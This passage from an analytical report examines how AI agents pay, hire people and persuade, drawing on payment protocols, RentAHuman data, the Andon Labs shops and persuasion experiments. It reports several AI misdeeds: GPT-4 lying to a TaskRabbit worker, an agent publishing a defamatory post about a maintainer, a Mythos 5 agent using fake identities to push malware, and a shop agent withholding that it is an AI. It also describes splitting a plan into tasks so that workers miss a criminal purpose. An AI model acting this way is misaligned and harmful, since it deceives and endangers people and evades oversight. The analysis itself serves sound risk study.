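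Visa's equivalent is Visa Intelligent Commerce, which extends Visa's existing systems for authorisation and fraud control to purchases that an agent starts. A separate standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps merchants tell legitimate shopping agents from other automated traffic. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, and it builds on Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to identify themselves to websites (Cloudflare, 2025). A merchant may know whose agent is ordering and still not know whether the owner agreed to the purchase.

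A *mandate* is a signed record of what an agent may buy, within which limits and for whom. The signature is cryptographic, so a merchant can verify who made it and detect any later change to the text. The best-known version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The first version of AP2, published in September 2025, had two kinds of mandate. One covers a particular basket, and the user signs it after seeing the items and the price. The other covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away, and might permit "up to $600 of oak, delivered by Friday". A mandate doesn't move money, so it works alongside a card or another means of payment. It restrains the agent only if someone in the payment chain checks the purchase against it and can refuse.

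The fourth option is a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the agent's software holds. No bank has to accept the agent as a customer, and the network checks only the signature and the balance. If the software signs a transfer, the money moves whether or not the owner intended it, and freezing or recovering it afterwards can be difficult. An owner can reduce the risk by putting only a small sum, such as $20, in the wallet, or by using a wallet service that won't sign transfers above a set amount.

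| Arrangement | What the agent's software can use | What limits its spending | What the merchant can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card in a browser | The saved card details | The card's limit and any cap the retailer offers | Often only that the card is valid |
| Tokenised card with recorded consent | A substitute card number | Conditions attached to the token | That an agent is buying, and what the user authorised |
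| Signed mandate | A record of permission, plus a separate means of payment | The mandate's terms, if someone checks them | What the user signed |
| Wallet with its key in the software | The private key | The balance, or a lower limit in the wallet | That the wallet can pay, but not necessarily who owns it |

These arrangements can overlap. A mandate may accompany a tokenised card, and a wallet may enforce a limit that its owner signed. Different arrangements also suit different sizes of purchase. Visa separates *macro commerce*, in which an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person, from *micro commerce*, in which one program pays another a few cents for data or computing. Cards work well for buying a flight, but a fixed card fee would exceed the price of a two-cent purchase.

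### An x402 payment, step by step

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that uses the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Engineers reserved the code in the 1990s for a kind of online payment that never became routine. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now looks after the protocol, with Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google among its members.

Suppose the shop's agent needs a report on road closures before it plans a delivery, and a data company sells these reports for two cents each.

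1. The agent's software requests the report, just as it would request a free web page.
2. The server replies with status code 402 and a price.
3. The wallet software checks the price against its limits and signs an authorisation to pay.
4. The software sends the same request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A *facilitator*, a service that handles settlement for sellers, verifies the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
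6. The server delivers the report.

The server's reply in step 2 might contain something like this (the example is invented, and a real reply has more fields):

```json
{
  "price": "0.02",
  "currency": "USDC",
  "network": "Base",
  "payTo": "the seller's wallet address",
  "expiresInSeconds": 60
}
```

USDC is a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. Base is a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The signature normally covers the amount and the recipient, so the data company can't raise the charge from two cents to two dollars after the agent signs. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, although the protocol also allows other forms of payment.

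Ordinarily, the shop would have to open an account with the data company, add a card or buy credit in advance, and receive an API key to include in its requests. With x402, the payment takes the place of the API key, and the data company doesn't need to know anything about the shop. The owner can therefore fund one wallet instead of opening an account with each supplier that accepts the protocol, and can give an agent access to all of those suppliers at once.

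In some set-ups, the model may not decide to pay. It requests the road report through a tool call, and the wallet software handles the 402 reply automatically. Hodge points out that controls such as a confirmation step or a review queue depend on a human decision, and an x402 payment has no obvious place for one. The owner has to set the limits beforehand.

An agent's wallet needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. If a wallet blocks any payment above ten cents but has no daily limit, an agent stuck in a loop could make a thousand ten-cent payments and lose $100 every hour. Hodge warns that systems for monitoring human payments handle this pattern badly, because each payment is too small to trigger a check on value, while there are far more of them than a person would make.

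The protocol also protects the seller better than the buyer. The data company can check the signature before it delivers, but the shop can't tell from the 402 reply whether the road report will be accurate. A bad purchase can also be hard to reverse. Visa notes that card dispute rules assume one identifiable order, whereas agents may transact thousands of times an hour and pay other agents that then pay others.

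### Nine payments within one budget

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, announced in June 2026, adds spending controls to this kind of payment. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. A business gives its agent a credential, sets what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and relies on the system to enforce those limits when the agent pays.

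Mastercard demonstrated the service in October at the Cloudflare Connect conference. According to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026), the marketing agency Hype asked an agent to prepare a sample campaign for a new protein bar and approved a budget. The agent bought social-media research from AIsa and eight campaign images through Cloudflare's AI Gateway. It made nine payments to the two suppliers, presumably one for the research and one for each image.

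The agent used x402 with a modified settlement step. It signed a voucher for each purchase. According to etailment's *Mastercard* (2026), the voucher was valid only within the permissions and spending limit that Hype had already approved. The supplier verified the voucher and delivered immediately. It could later redeem several vouchers together instead of putting every payment through the blockchain, so nine vouchers for two suppliers could, in principle, need only two settlements.

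This separates authorising a payment from settling it. Settling later makes small purchases cheaper to process, but the supplier delivers before it is paid, so it relies on the funds or the guarantee behind the voucher. Mastercard's role here resembles its role in an ordinary card purchase. Hype needed no account with either supplier, and etailment reports that all nine payments stayed within the budget.

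Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of an agent building a coffee shop's website. The agent first chooses suppliers and presents a plan with an estimated cost, but the owner still makes the most important decision, which is whether to approve the budget. Judging the whole plan at once is probably more useful than approving eight images one at a time, though the agent can still waste the money on poor images without exceeding the limit.

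The demonstration is good evidence that the parts can work together, but it provides little evidence about how they would cope with a dishonest supplier or a confused agent, since Mastercard and its partners arranged the task. The Block describes the service as a pilot that isn't yet commercially available. In a separate pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services through the payments company Antom within limits a business had set.

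### How much do agents actually spend?

Blockchain payments are public, so x402 payments are easier to measure than card purchases. Published figures still differ enormously, mainly because analysts disagree about what to count.

Visa and Artemis count 109.6 million x402 transactions worth about $15.0 million, or about $0.14 each, between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, after removing activity they identified as tests or self-trading. For the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, they count 115,000 transactions worth about $25,000, or about $0.22 each, during its first few weeks. Visa's summary gives the average for both as "a fraction of a cent", which doesn't fit these totals. That figure may refer to a typical payment, since a few large payments can pull the mean far above the median.

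A service's owner can cheaply inflate its raw payment count by paying themselves. Suppose someone owns a wallet holding $10 and a service that charges ten cents. The wallet pays the service a hundred times, the owner moves the $10 back, and the cycle repeats. After a thousand cycles, the service looks popular because the blockchain shows 100,000 payments worth $10,000, but the owner has sold nothing to anyone else and has lost at most the fees.

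Removing such activity cuts the payment total by about half in Hodge's analysis. The analysis starts with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments through known facilitators since May 2025, on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon. It then removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which leaves $25.62 million.

Even then, most of what remains may not come from AI agents. A script that buys the same weather report every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided to buy it. Hodge therefore applied two tests. The permissive test counts payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Of the $25.62 million, paid over roughly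 sixteen months, 7.5% (about $1.9 million) looks agentic on the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) on the strict one.

These estimates could be too low because, as Hodge acknowledges, an agent that does one job and always pays the same price for it would be counted as a script. But only a very large correction would make the sums substantial, since agents' estimated spending is about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The analysis also finds that the number of agents peaked in mid-2026 and then fell.

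The figure that drew most attention in October came from Chainalysis, another analytics company. Grigera Naón reports that it counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. The Turkish article *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* points out that this is a number of payments, not of users or dollars. More than 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less, and together those can't have come to much more than $12 million. The published total also has no stated adjustment for self-dealing.

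Chainalysis offers some evidence of more regular use. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. Of the wallets that first received money in the second quarter of 2026, 89.3% received more within 30 days, compared with 70.6% for the third quarter of 2025. This suggests that people are funding continuing work. But these percentages cover only wallets that made payments on at least two separate days, which excludes most one-off experiments. The faster spending also may not come from AI systems, since an ordinary script can spend a deposit within minutes.

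Other totals are harder to reconcile. Bitquery, also an analytics company, found $2.59 billion in x402-style payments in August, but $2.27 billion of it went through one contract that transfers USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. The remaining $317 million is about six times what Hodge found over the whole period. Hodge counted only known facilitators on three blockchains, and Bitquery apparently counted more broadly. Polygon's *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines* (2026) claims that 95% of all x402 transactions settled on Polygon as of June, and reports 15.5 million transactions there. The 95% can't be a share of all payments to date if Visa and Artemis had already counted 109.6 million in April. It may describe a short recent period.

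| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, before screening | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after screening | Same | Not given | $25.62 million |
| Hodge, apparently by agents | Same | Not given | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |
| Chainalysis, Base only | 16 months to September 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
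| Bitquery, without the transfer contract | August | Not given | $317 million |

Hodge's range is the most useful of these figures for judging how much AI agents spend through x402, because it is the only one based on an attempt to separate agents from other software.

### Has agent spending reached a turning point?

Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that "what we're witnessing is a bit of a turning point." He credits personal agents for the general public, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A year earlier, he had expected more technical tools to lead.

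The x402 figures can't show whether he is right, because a person who asks Muse to buy shoes will probably pay by card, and the blockchain totals don't include card purchases. Small payments between programs could stay negligible while consumer purchases grew quickly, or the reverse.

Companies seem to be offering ways for AI agents to make purchases faster than consumers are accepting them. OpenAI has launched a wallet for ChatGPT. But in a survey by the identity software company Okta, reported by Digiday, only 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they wouldn't do so at all. Among early adopters, 62% were likely to. Merchants aren't fully ready either. In a Gartner survey, 30% of senior marketing leaders had designed interfaces or workflows for transactions by agents.

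When the service launched in June, Lambert was more cautious about revenue than about adoption. Bitcoinist's *Mastercard Just Built A Payment Network For AI Agents*, relaying a Fortune interview, reports that he didn't expect significant revenue within twelve months but saw a meaningful new market over five years. This is consistent with his October remark, because a service can gain many users while most of them spend a few cents at a time.

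## How can an AI system get people to work for it?

An agent with money can also buy other people's work. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 describes the best-known early example. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The worker first asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

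Humans arranged most of this. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release, set the goal. One of its researchers suggested TaskRabbit, operated the website and passed messages between the model and the worker, because GPT-4 had no browser. The account and the money weren't the model's either. But GPT-4 did write the lie. When the researcher prompted it to reason aloud, it wrote that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should invent an excuse.

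The researchers therefore supplied nearly all the implementation capacity. The episode is good evidence that a model could deceive a worker in writing, but very weak evidence that it could have hired one. Three years later, software could do most of what the researchers had done by hand.

### Hiring through an interface

An agent can hire people through an ordinary freelance site such as Fiverr or Upwork if its user supplies card details or a login, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. RentAHuman, a marketplace that attracted wide press coverage in February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people directly. It offers an API and an MCP server, as well as a website for human customers.

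Suppose the furniture shop's agent needs a photograph of the hotel's loading entrance before the van sets out. Hiring someone to take it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent searches for workers near the hotel. The platform returns profiles with skills, locations, hourly rates and wallet addresses.
2. The agent books one of them, or posts a *bounty*, a public task with a description, a price and a number of places. Here it offers $15 and one place.
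3. The platform holds the $15 in escrow, so that neither side has to trust the other with it.
4. Workers apply, and the agent picks one.
5. The worker takes the photograph and submits it as proof.
6. The agent accepts the proof, and the platform releases the money.

The agent still has to judge the proof, and if it has never seen the hotel, it may accept a clear photograph of the wrong door.

The price on a bounty is per worker, so one posting can hire many people. A $1 task with 500 places costs up to $500 and takes no more effort to post than a task for one person, though each worker still has to agree to do it.

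### What was on offer at RentAHuman

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public postings on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after launch. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, 52 through the API and 47 through the MCP server.

The two researchers call 32.7% a lower bound, because a program that operates a browser looks like a person using the website. It is a lower bound on automated postings, but not on tasks that an AI system decided to post, because a person can write a script that uses the API or tell an assistant exactly what to post. The number of tasks that AI systems decided to post could be higher or lower than 99. The platform's labels don't help, since they describe 300 of the 303 posters as human.

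Some of the postings do look automated. One account on the MCP channel, which used "Claude" as one of its three display names, posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system posted tasks in which workers had to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address where software could read it. But some of those addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it, so workers who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to their own machines. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the addresses as a sign of a closed automatic loop. The addresses probably do show that software wrote the postings, but the system couldn't have received answers that workers sent to 127.0.0.1.

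The share of programmatic postings also fell to 24.3% after the first five days. Some of the early ones may have come from people testing a new tool out of curiosity.

The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of postings offered less than $10. That median combines fixed prices and hourly rates and covers harmless tasks as well as abusive ones, although the paper's abstract presents it as the price of abuse. Four of the six categories of abuse the researchers identified had median prices between $1 and $13.

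RentAHuman said that 539,000 people had registered as workers, but very few of them can have found work there. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places. One table in the paper puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, but elsewhere the paper appears to count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. It also states that 97.4% of postings were at least partly filled. This looks like a mistake, because 97.4% is what you get by dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 postings, and 168 of the postings were still open. The paper gives the number of applications as about 30,000 in one part and about 51,000 in another. Even with the lower number of applications and the higher number of filled places, there were about a hundred applications for each filled place.

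A filled place doesn't mean the job was finished, either. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had filled no places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters got the work out of applicants and then closed the task without hiring or paying anyone. One of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and was never accepted or paid. This was only one test, and many of the 35 posters may have just given up on hiring anyone.

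The researchers also checked the postings for six kinds of security concern: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance and verification, social-media manipulation, bypassing authentication, and referral fraud. Seven simple screening rules, such as one that detects requests to move the conversation off the platform, flagged 52 postings (17.2%) with one false positive.

The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 postings, so the error rate on new ones is unknown.

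The count of abusive postings is also uncertain, because the paper says the rules flagged 51 postings correctly but lists only 35 cases in its six categories. At least one of those cases looks harmless. The posting, as Krook quotes it, asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" in Barcelona at an exact time. It sounds sinister if described only as a request to meet a named person and hand over an item.

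Abuse also occurs in markets that weren't built for AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier researchers who found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse.

When Krook looked at the site in late March, it listed jobs such as tasting food, reviewing a restaurant and surveying a high school in Haiti. He found its operation and funding opaque, and some users were calling it a scam. Both accounts come from the platform's first two months, so they don't show whether customers later filled more of the places. They also provide little evidence of physical work, since 91.7% of the February postings allowed remote work.

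### An AI manager in San Francisco

Managing staff for months is a harder test than posting a task. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, though press reports disagree about which. Its instructions were to open a shop and make a profit.

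| | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Money and premises | Spent from a $100,000 budget with a company card | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and supplied the money |
| Hiring | Advertised the jobs, interviewed by phone and made offers | Andon Labs became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
| Daily running | Chose the stock, set prices and hours, kept the rota | Staff greeted customers and restocked the shelves |
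| Dismissal | Wrote the lateness policy and recommended that one worker go | Andon Labs prompted the review, checked the recommendation and carried it out |

People applied for the jobs and took them. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked, so someone could have accepted a job without knowing that an AI would manage them. Luna said that mentioning that it was an AI in the advertisement would put off good candidates.

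Luna was worse at organising people once it had recruited them. It lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a shopfront in California. It arranged for an internet engineer to visit at 8 a.m. on a Sunday, then told Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who was its main contact, to be there. Stamm told NBC News that Luna hadn't checked whether she was free.

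In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which the company believed was a first for an AI boss. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of the handbook. For months it gave warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".

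That is a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, people at the company reviewed the recommendation, and a person delivered the news, as Luna had suggested. Andon Labs was open about its part and described the case as "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It also replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones also recommended dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. But if the replay included the same reminder, it tested whether a model would agree to a dismissal rather than initiate one.

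One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claimed 13 days after the shop opened that revenue was growing, but by August the shop had still not made a profit.

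Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, handles hiring and stock. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. By early May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

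One company ran both experiments, chose the tasks and paid the wages, and it profits from the publicity. The experiments show that an AI system can recruit people through ordinary channels and direct them for months. They provide much less evidence about what an AI system could do without a company to sign the lease, employ the staff and notice when the rules are missing.

### Why labour is harder to separate than a tool

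People often correct an AI agent's bad instructions, whereas a purchasing tool either returns an error or buys the wrong thing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the café's AI manager, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could correct the plan because they knew what the café was for and what its kitchen could do. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's terms, they supplied situational awareness and local planning that Mona lacked.

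An AI system that plans poorly may get more out of a good employee than out of a good API. But workers may ask what a job is for, refuse parts of it, complain to the authorities or resign. They can also be late for most of their shifts (17 out of 23, for example), a problem that doesn't arise with an access token.

An AI system that hires people also needs other kinds of capacity to make use of their labour. The Next Web describes two doctors who visited Andon Market in June to buy mugs. Luna was offline, and no one had authorised the employee on duty to take cash, card or online payments, so the shop couldn't sell them the mugs. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email instead.

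Luna also couldn't take its staff elsewhere, because their contracts are with Andon Labs. The company could replace Luna with another agent or a person, and the employees would still have their jobs.

Marketplaces make labour more like a tool by dividing it into small tasks, each with a price and a way to prove it was done. This makes workers easier to replace, but the employer loses much of their judgement. A driver who works for the furniture shop will mention that the van won't fit under a bridge near the hotel, but a stranger paid $15 to photograph the hotel's entrance doesn't know there is a van. The stranger also knows too little to object to the wider plan, so an employer who wants workers' judgement has to accept, to some extent, that they may object.

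### Workers who don't know what their task is for

Krook argues that hired people, whom he calls "taskers", already give AI agents physical abilities that earlier writers expected to require advanced robots. Through a tasker, an agent can drive a car, move an object, meet someone or check by smell whether food has gone off. This seems right as a claim about what is possible, since people already do something similar when they book a courier online.

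More worryingly, he claims that the people involved need not know what they are helping with. An agent can divide a plan into tasks that are each lawful and ordinary, then give them to different people. For example, the shop's agent could pay one person to photograph the hotel's entrance, another to ask about the size of its lift and a third to time the drive, without any of them learning that forty chairs were on the way. An agent with a criminal plan could use people in the same way.

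English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an *innocent agent*, and normally treats whoever used that person as the perpetrator. Krook points out that this doesn't work if an AI system used the person, because the law doesn't recognise the system as a person or attribute intent to it. The system's user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen the result. There could then be no one to convict, even though the crime has a victim, which philosophers and lawyers call a *responsibility gap*.

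Krook estimates the size of the gap using five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and only one party has to be guilty for someone to be held responsible for a crime. By Krook's own analysis, a user who sets out to commit a crime through an agent is liable, and a tasker who suspects the truth and avoids asking is potentially liable too. The gap remains where the taskers knew nothing and the user is either unknown or meant no harm.

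Among other remedies, he proposes holding users and taskers strictly liable, without proof of intent or negligence, where a risk is common knowledge. This has some appeal for users, because they choose to give an agent money and a way to hire. It is harder to defend for taskers, who in February couldn't tell from a RentAHuman posting whether a person or a program had written it.

### Would workers or platforms notice?

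The TaskRabbit worker noticed something odd, asked about it, and carried on after a one-line excuse. On RentAHuman, a posting that openly asked for help with account fraud had 841 views and 87 applications, or about one application for every ten views, compared with a site average of about one in nineteen. The posting's obviously dubious purpose didn't keep applicants away, though applying isn't the same as doing the work, and the reasons other viewers didn't apply are unknown.

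These postings test whether people will knowingly take dubious work, not whether they would recognize a dubious plan that has been split into harmless tasks. A worker given one of those tasks has much less reason to be suspicious. Longer or more skilled jobs are harder to disguise because the worker needs more context to do them well and has more time to think about it.

Secrecy also makes a plan harder to carry out. The baristas could stop Mona from cooking eggs in the oven only because they knew what Mona was trying to do. If no worker knows the purpose, the agent has to catch every mistake itself, and Luna couldn't keep track of a staff rota. This gives some protection for now, but only while AI systems remain poor at coordination.

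A platform can see more than any one worker because it has all of a customer's postings. The seven screening rules apply to each posting separately, so the screening doesn't use this wider view. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a request to confirm a building's opening hours looks the same whatever the answer is for. The rules would probably catch careless fraud but miss a plan split carefully across several postings.

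Their other proposals are more promising here. A platform could limit how quickly one account posts tasks, require a person to approve large or risky ones, and tell workers whether a program posted the task. It could also require customers to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task. None of this appeared to be in place in February, when one account could post under three different names. If an agent spread its tasks across several platforms, none of them would see the whole plan. If the payments all came from the same card or wallet, they might be easier to connect than the tasks.

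## How far can influence be separated from the one who holds it?

An agent can pay people for help by posting a job on RentAHuman. People also do things without pay because someone has persuaded them or because they trust whoever is asking. This kind of influence has three parts. *Skill* is the ability to find words that change what a person thinks or does. *Reach* is whatever puts those words in front of people, such as accounts, mailing lists and advertising. *Standing* is the trust that a known identity has earned.

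Suppose the furniture shop wants the hotel to replace its dining chairs. The shop needs a good pitch and the purchasing manager's address, and it helps a great deal if the last forty chairs it sold the hotel arrived on time and haven't broken. A rival could copy the pitch and buy the address, but it couldn't acquire the manager's past experience with the shop.

| | Defined interface | Works for any holder | Transferable | Agent survives withdrawal |
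|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, if the model has an API | Yes, for anyone who can run or rent the model | Yes, by copying, and the first holder keeps it | Only in part: removing it means changing the model or how it runs |
| Reach | Yes | Mostly | Yes, though a platform may forbid it | Yes |
| Standing | No | No | Barely | Usually |

An AI system's skill at persuasion belongs to the model, so two rival shops can rent it at the same time, whereas a human persuader's skill stays with the person. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's terms, this skill is mostly planning, since it consists of choosing what to say to whom. Reach and standing are closer to implementation capacity, because they determine whether the chosen words have any effect.

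Reach is easy to buy, sometimes by paying people to follow a page, and a platform can remove it by closing an account. But reach often includes some standing with the people reached. If a shop sells its mailing list, the buyer gets every address, but the customers then receive email from a firm they have never dealt with.

### How skilled are AI systems at persuading?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human experts. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to be persuaded and 18,978 text conversations. Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic as a control. The researchers didn't tell participants which they had. In the first three experiments, each conversation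 concerned one of ten British policy proposals, and participants rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after.

The human persuaders were laypeople, world-championship debaters, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. Some debaters later got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

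In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Every group of human experts did worse:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay between messages | Effect compared with the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
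| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Professional canvassers | Not given | Not given | 5.9 points lower |

When the AI was limited to short messages sent slowly, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 when unrestricted. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The evidence about claims is correlational, but the limits on length and speed were an experimental treatment. A platform that allowed only short messages, with a wait between them, could therefore remove much of the AI's advantage without changing the model.

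The fourth experiment involved real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the November revision changed this to more than three times.

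The difference of 14.7p is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, and the ratio would vary a lot across that range. The ratio also compares increases over the control group, so it doesn't mean that Claude's participants gave three times as much in total.

### What did the researchers supply?

Above all, the researchers supplied an attentive audience. Participants came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned about £12 an hour. They had to stay for at least two turns, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. An agent outside a study first has to find people and get them to reply.

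The typical conversation in the donation experiment lasted about ten minutes and raised giving by 21p. At £12 an hour, ten minutes of someone's attention costs £2, far more than the extra donation. Nobody could give more than £1, though, so this isn't a fair estimate of what an AI fundraiser could earn.

The researchers also provided the chat platform, the money to give away and a prompt telling the model which strategy to use. Claude and the canvassers could both rely on Save the Children's reputation, which they didn't have to earn during the conversation. A stranger asking for money for an unknown charity would have found it harder. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that an AI might not have the same advantage over someone the audience already trusts.

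The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An agent that wants to keep people persuaded may therefore need to stay able to reach them and talk to them again.

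### Two attempts to pressure software maintainers

Open-source software offers a test outside the laboratory. Anyone can easily open an account on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and propose a change to a project. A maintainer then decides whether to accept it, based on the quality of the code and how much they trust whoever wrote it.

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who closed the request, gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He closed it because matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The project had adopted this policy after a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post, with some invented details,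 accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom".

The attack didn't get the code accepted. Shambaugh called it "ineffectual", and the agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects. It isn't clear how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh thought a human had probably not told it to write the post, and reported in a follow-up that its operator had come forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. 404 Media's *ars technica pulls article with ai fabricated quotes about ai generated article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as AI agents elsewhere.

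The second case occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also supported Hackenburg's experiments. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public project and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

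The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned him that the code contained malware, and that the agent used a second account to try to discredit the student. The agent had obtained accounts and a real person's attention, but no approval. AISI found no resulting harm but says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

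AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The episode is good evidence that an agent can attempt this kind of deception without being instructed to, but it is little help in estimating how often one would do so in ordinary use.

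The July agent tried to fake standing by using several accounts that agreed with each other, which can look like a community. But new accounts have no history, so a careful maintainer has little reason to give them weight. Reach proved much easier to pass on. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, although nobody had arranged the transfer.

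MJ Rathbun tried instead to damage someone else's standing, which may be easier. A stranger who reads an accusation may half believe it without knowing anything about the accuser. Shambaugh thinks a similar attack would work today against the right person. He also asks what would happen if a future employer's AI system found the post while reviewing his job application.

### Can an openly artificial identity earn trust?

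Unlike a fake identity, an openly artificial one doesn't risk losing everything by being exposed, and a few such identities have large audiences. The best known is Neuro-sama, an animated character on the streaming site Twitch whose speech comes from a language model. According to TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human*, the channel had more than 160,000 active subscribers in January 2026, compared with about 74,000 for Jynxzi, the leading human streamer.

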